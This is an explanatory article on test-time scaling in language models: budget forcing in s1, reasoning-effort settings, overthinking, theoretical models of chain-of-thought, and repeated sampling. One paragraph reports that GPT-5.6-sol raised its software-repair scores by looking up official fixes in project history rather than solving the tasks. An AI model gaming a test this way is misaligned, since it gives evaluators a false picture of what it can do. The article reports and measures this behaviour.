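Accuracy often rises steadily with the length of a model's reasoning, but this may not mean that the model is working out more as it goes. Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, found a more mundane explanation for one well-known method. The method was used with s1, a model fine-tuned on 1,000 questions with reasoning copied from a stronger model. Its developers shortened its reasoning by cutting it off at a maximum length, and lengthened it by adding "Wait" whenever the model was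 about to stop.

Wu tested the two interventions separately on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. When the reasoning was cut short, scores rose with the token limit in all four models tested, including two that had never trained on long reasoning. This happens because some solutions are longer than others. If ten problems need fewer than 1,000 tokens and another ten need between 1,000 and 4,000, raising the limit from 1,000 to 4,000 doubles the score, even though the model could already solve all 20.

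Adding "Wait" twice raised average accuracy only slightly, by between 0 and 3.3 percentage points (3.3 points is one problem). After the first "Wait", between 70 and 99 per cent of answers stayed the same, depending on the model. After the second, DeepSeek-V3 repeated its previous response word for word in 87 per cent of cases. The s1 model improved at the fourth "Wait" and got worse at the fifth, because it kept switching between answers to the same problem. A cue to reconsider had helped more in d'Aliberti and Ribeiro's experiment on MATH500, so the benefit probably depends on the model and on how hard the problems are.

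DeepSeek's graph for R1-Zero looks similar to the s1 curve, but it shows the effect of training. R1-Zero's reasoning became longer and more accurate during reinforcement learning, so each point on the graph comes from a checkpoint with different weights. The s1 curve shows how much accuracy a single trained model loses when someone cuts its reasoning short.

### Stronger models and higher effort settings

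Many current models let the user choose how much effort to spend on reasoning. The biggest gain often comes from switching reasoning on at all. *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026) tested models on words whose meaning depends on context. GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy rose from 0.156 without reasoning to 0.942 at the highest setting, but three increases in effort made other models less accurate.

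Once reasoning is turned on, more of it tends to improve scores only slightly. *ReasonLab* (2026) raised the reasoning allowance of four models eightfold on multiple-choice questions, and scores rose by 0.5 to 2.1 percentage points. The models used only 7 to 20 per cent of the larger allowance on average, so they had mostly stopped before reaching the limit. *The Reasoning Tax* (Wani, Dholakia and Ellison, 2026) reports that moving GPT-5.5 from high to extra-high effort added 0.3 points, or less than one question, on GPQA Diamond, a test of 198 graduate-level science questions.

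Wani and colleagues also found that reasoning helped most per token on tasks in which each step depends on the last, such as competition mathematics, and least on tests of knowledge. This would be expected if written steps let a model chain together things it already knows, although some knowledge tests also left less room for improvement because scores were high without reasoning. Extra computation also helps less when a model lacks an ability the task requires. On a visual test in *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026), GPT-5.5's score rose only from 2.4 to 10.6 per cent at almost a hundred times the cost, and spending 31 times as much on Fable 5 brought no improvement. This was apparently because the models failed to find the right evidence in the image.

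A model can also fail problems at higher effort that it solved at lower effort. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, tested eight models on 89 command-line tasks. When GPT-5.6-sol moved from high to extra-high effort, it solved five new tasks but failed eight that it had solved before, so its total fell from 76 to 73. Each task ran only once per setting, and a check with repeated runs found such reversals about as often as chance would produce them. The drop therefore does not prove that extra effort did damage, but it does show that a single run is weak evidence of a small gain.

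The same team found that some gains from higher effort came from finding leaked answers rather than solving the problems. On a set of software repair tasks, GPT-5.6-sol looked up the official fix in the project's history on 15.9 per cent of tasks at low effort and 75.0 per cent at extra-high effort. When the team removed the history and restricted internet access, the model's success rate at extra-high effort fell from 77.3 to 59.1 per cent.

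### Losing a correct answer

Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, looked for cases in which a model reaches the right answer, keeps reasoning and ends with a wrong one. They cut each chain of thought after every step and made the model answer immediately. They tested mainly models that reason about images. On the MMStar benchmark, the model VL-Rethinker ended with the right answer 63.0 per cent of the time. It would have scored 76.7 per cent if it had been stopped at the first step from which it could answer correctly. The researchers report the same effect in text-only models.

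Nobody can stop a model that way in practice, because it requires knowing the answer. The comparison also favours stopping early, because a model forced to answer after each of 15 steps gets 15 chances to be right, and a lucky guess counts as a correct answer that it later lost. Guessing can't be the whole explanation, though, since lost answers were more common on open questions (24 per cent) than on multiple-choice ones (11 per cent), where guessing is easier.

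Distracting details are one cause of such failures. *Inverse scaling in test time compute*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a simple counting question surrounded by irrelevant information. The answer is 2, but Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek R1 became less accurate when they reasoned for longer, because they tried to use the irrelevant information.

### Reasoning as repeated correction

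Two theoretical papers explain improvement, levelling off and overthinking in a model simple enough to solve. The model, a transformer with one layer of simplified attention, is given pairs of inputs x and outputs y produced by a hidden list of weights w, and has to estimate w. It learns in training to do this in a single step. At inference it adds its estimate to the prompt and uses the same layer to correct it. Each correction stands for one step in a chain of thought.

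Javanmard, Mirzasoleiman and Mirrokni (2025) showed in *Understanding the Role of Training Data in Test-Time Scaling* that each step resembles a step of Newton's method, a standard way to find the minimum of a function. In any one direction of the input, a step multiplies the error by about 1 − s/g, where s is how much the test inputs vary in that direction and g is roughly how much variation the model was trained on.

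If s/g is 0.5, the error halves with every step. If it is 2.2, each correction overshoots and multiplies the error by −1.2. Suppose a problem has one direction of each type, with starting errors of 1 and 0.1 respectively. The sum of the squared errors falls from 1.01 to about 0.05 after three steps, as the first error shrinks. It then rises because the second error keeps growing, and by step 13 the estimate is worse than at the start. A model can therefore overthink because of a direction that contributed little to the initial error.

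Where training has covered every direction well, extra steps can replace training data of a certain type. Javanmard and colleagues bound the squared error by approximately

d × (1 + n/(1 + H))^(−2k),

where d is the number of hidden weights, n the number of examples in each training prompt, k the number of reasoning steps, and H a measure of difficulty that is high when some directions vary very little. With ten equally varied directions, H is 10. Five steps after training on prompts of 20 examples then give almost the same bound as eight steps after training on prompts of 10. The result assumes that the test prompt contains plenty of examples.

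The team saw the same pattern in a GPT-2-style transformer with 9.5 million parameters. Longer reasoning reduced the error when training and test inputs were alike, and increased it when the training data underrepresented some directions. Their evidence from a real language model is weaker. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on polynomial roots and then tested it on greatest common divisors. It scored 1.4 points below the original model on short answers and 6.4 points below it on long ones. But the model itself determined how long it reasoned, so the short and long answers may come from different problems.

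### A sharp boundary

*An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning* (Takanami and Pehlevan, 2026) finds that a model trained on too few different tasks overthinks even when training and test problems come from the same source. After a large number of steps t, the error differs from its final level by an amount proportional to Λᵗ/√t, where Λ depends on the numbers of training tasks and examples per prompt, relative to the number of hidden weights. Further steps are safe if Λ is below 1, but the error grows without limit if Λ is above 1. If Λ is exactly 1, the model keeps improving, but slowly.

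The table applies their formula to a problem with 50 hidden weights and noise-free training data. The formula is exact only for very large problems, so the numbers are approximate.

| Examples per prompt | Training tasks needed for Λ below 1 | Effect of many steps after training on 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 300 | Error falls from 1 to about 0.56 and stays there |
| 45 | 1,900 | Error eventually grows without limit |
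| 100 | 175 | Error approaches zero |

With 25 examples, the prompt doesn't contain enough information to determine 50 weights, and more reasoning can't supply the rest. With 45, the model has more information, but its corrections are unstable, so in the long run it does worse than with 25. In that case, the error is lowest at a particular number of steps. Near the boundary, halving the shortage of training tasks doubles this number and reduces the lowest error by about 29 per cent.

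Takanami and Pehlevan do not rigorously prove one step of the derivation, but the formula agrees closely with their simulations. Small models with standard softmax attention showed the same three types of curve, though their errors fell more slowly.

The authors call the boundary a phase transition, a term researchers also use for grokking, but grokking happens over training time, in one network with a fixed set of examples. The formula here doesn't include training time, because the theory considers each model at the end of its training, when its loss is as low as it can go. It describes what happens when the number of tasks, examples or reasoning steps changes, not how a model memorises first and generalises later. The closest concept in the theory of grokking is the critical dataset size, which also separates two outcomes according to the amount of data.

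The change becomes sharper as the number of steps grows. Two models with Λ of 0.99 and 1.01 are nearly indistinguishable at first. After 20 steps, the factor Λᵗ is 0.82 for one and 1.22 for the other, and after 500 steps it is 0.007 and 145. Tests limited to short chains of thought would therefore show a gradual change, even though the theory predicts a sharp one for long chains.

### Many attempts instead of one long one

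A user can also spend computation on separate attempts and keep any that passes a check. If a model solves a problem in 2 per cent of its attempts, the chance of at least one success in k independent attempts is 1 − 0.98ᵏ, which is 18 per cent for 10 attempts, 51 per cent for 35 and 87 per cent for 100. This chance rises smoothly with k, while the success rate of each attempt stays at 2 per cent. A report that compares only one attempt with a hundred would show a jump from 2 to 87 per cent, which would look like a new ability.

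The 87 per cent figure assumes a perfect checker. Suppose the checker accepts every right answer but also 1 per cent of the wrong ones, and the user takes the first answer it accepts. The chance of ending up with a right answer within 100 attempts then falls to about 64 per cent. Without a checker, a vote among the attempts would usually fail, because an answer that appears twice in a hundred is unlikely to be the most common.

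The formula also applies only to a single problem. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, point out that applying it to a benchmark's average success rate gives too high a figure. An average of 2 per cent could mean that the model solves each problem in 2 per cent of its attempts, so that 100 attempts at each would solve 87 per cent of them. It could also mean that the model solves a fifth of the problems in 10 per cent of its attempts and never solves the rest, so that it could not solve more than 20 per cent however many attempts it made.

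Sampling many answers at inference can be a reason to train a model on more text relative to its size. Roberts and colleagues fitted their formulas to 106 models with up to 901 million parameters and asked how best to divide a fixed training budget between model size and amount of text when users will sample repeatedly. The best choice was a much smaller model trained on far more text per parameter than the usual rule recommends, because a small model can make more attempts with the same computation.
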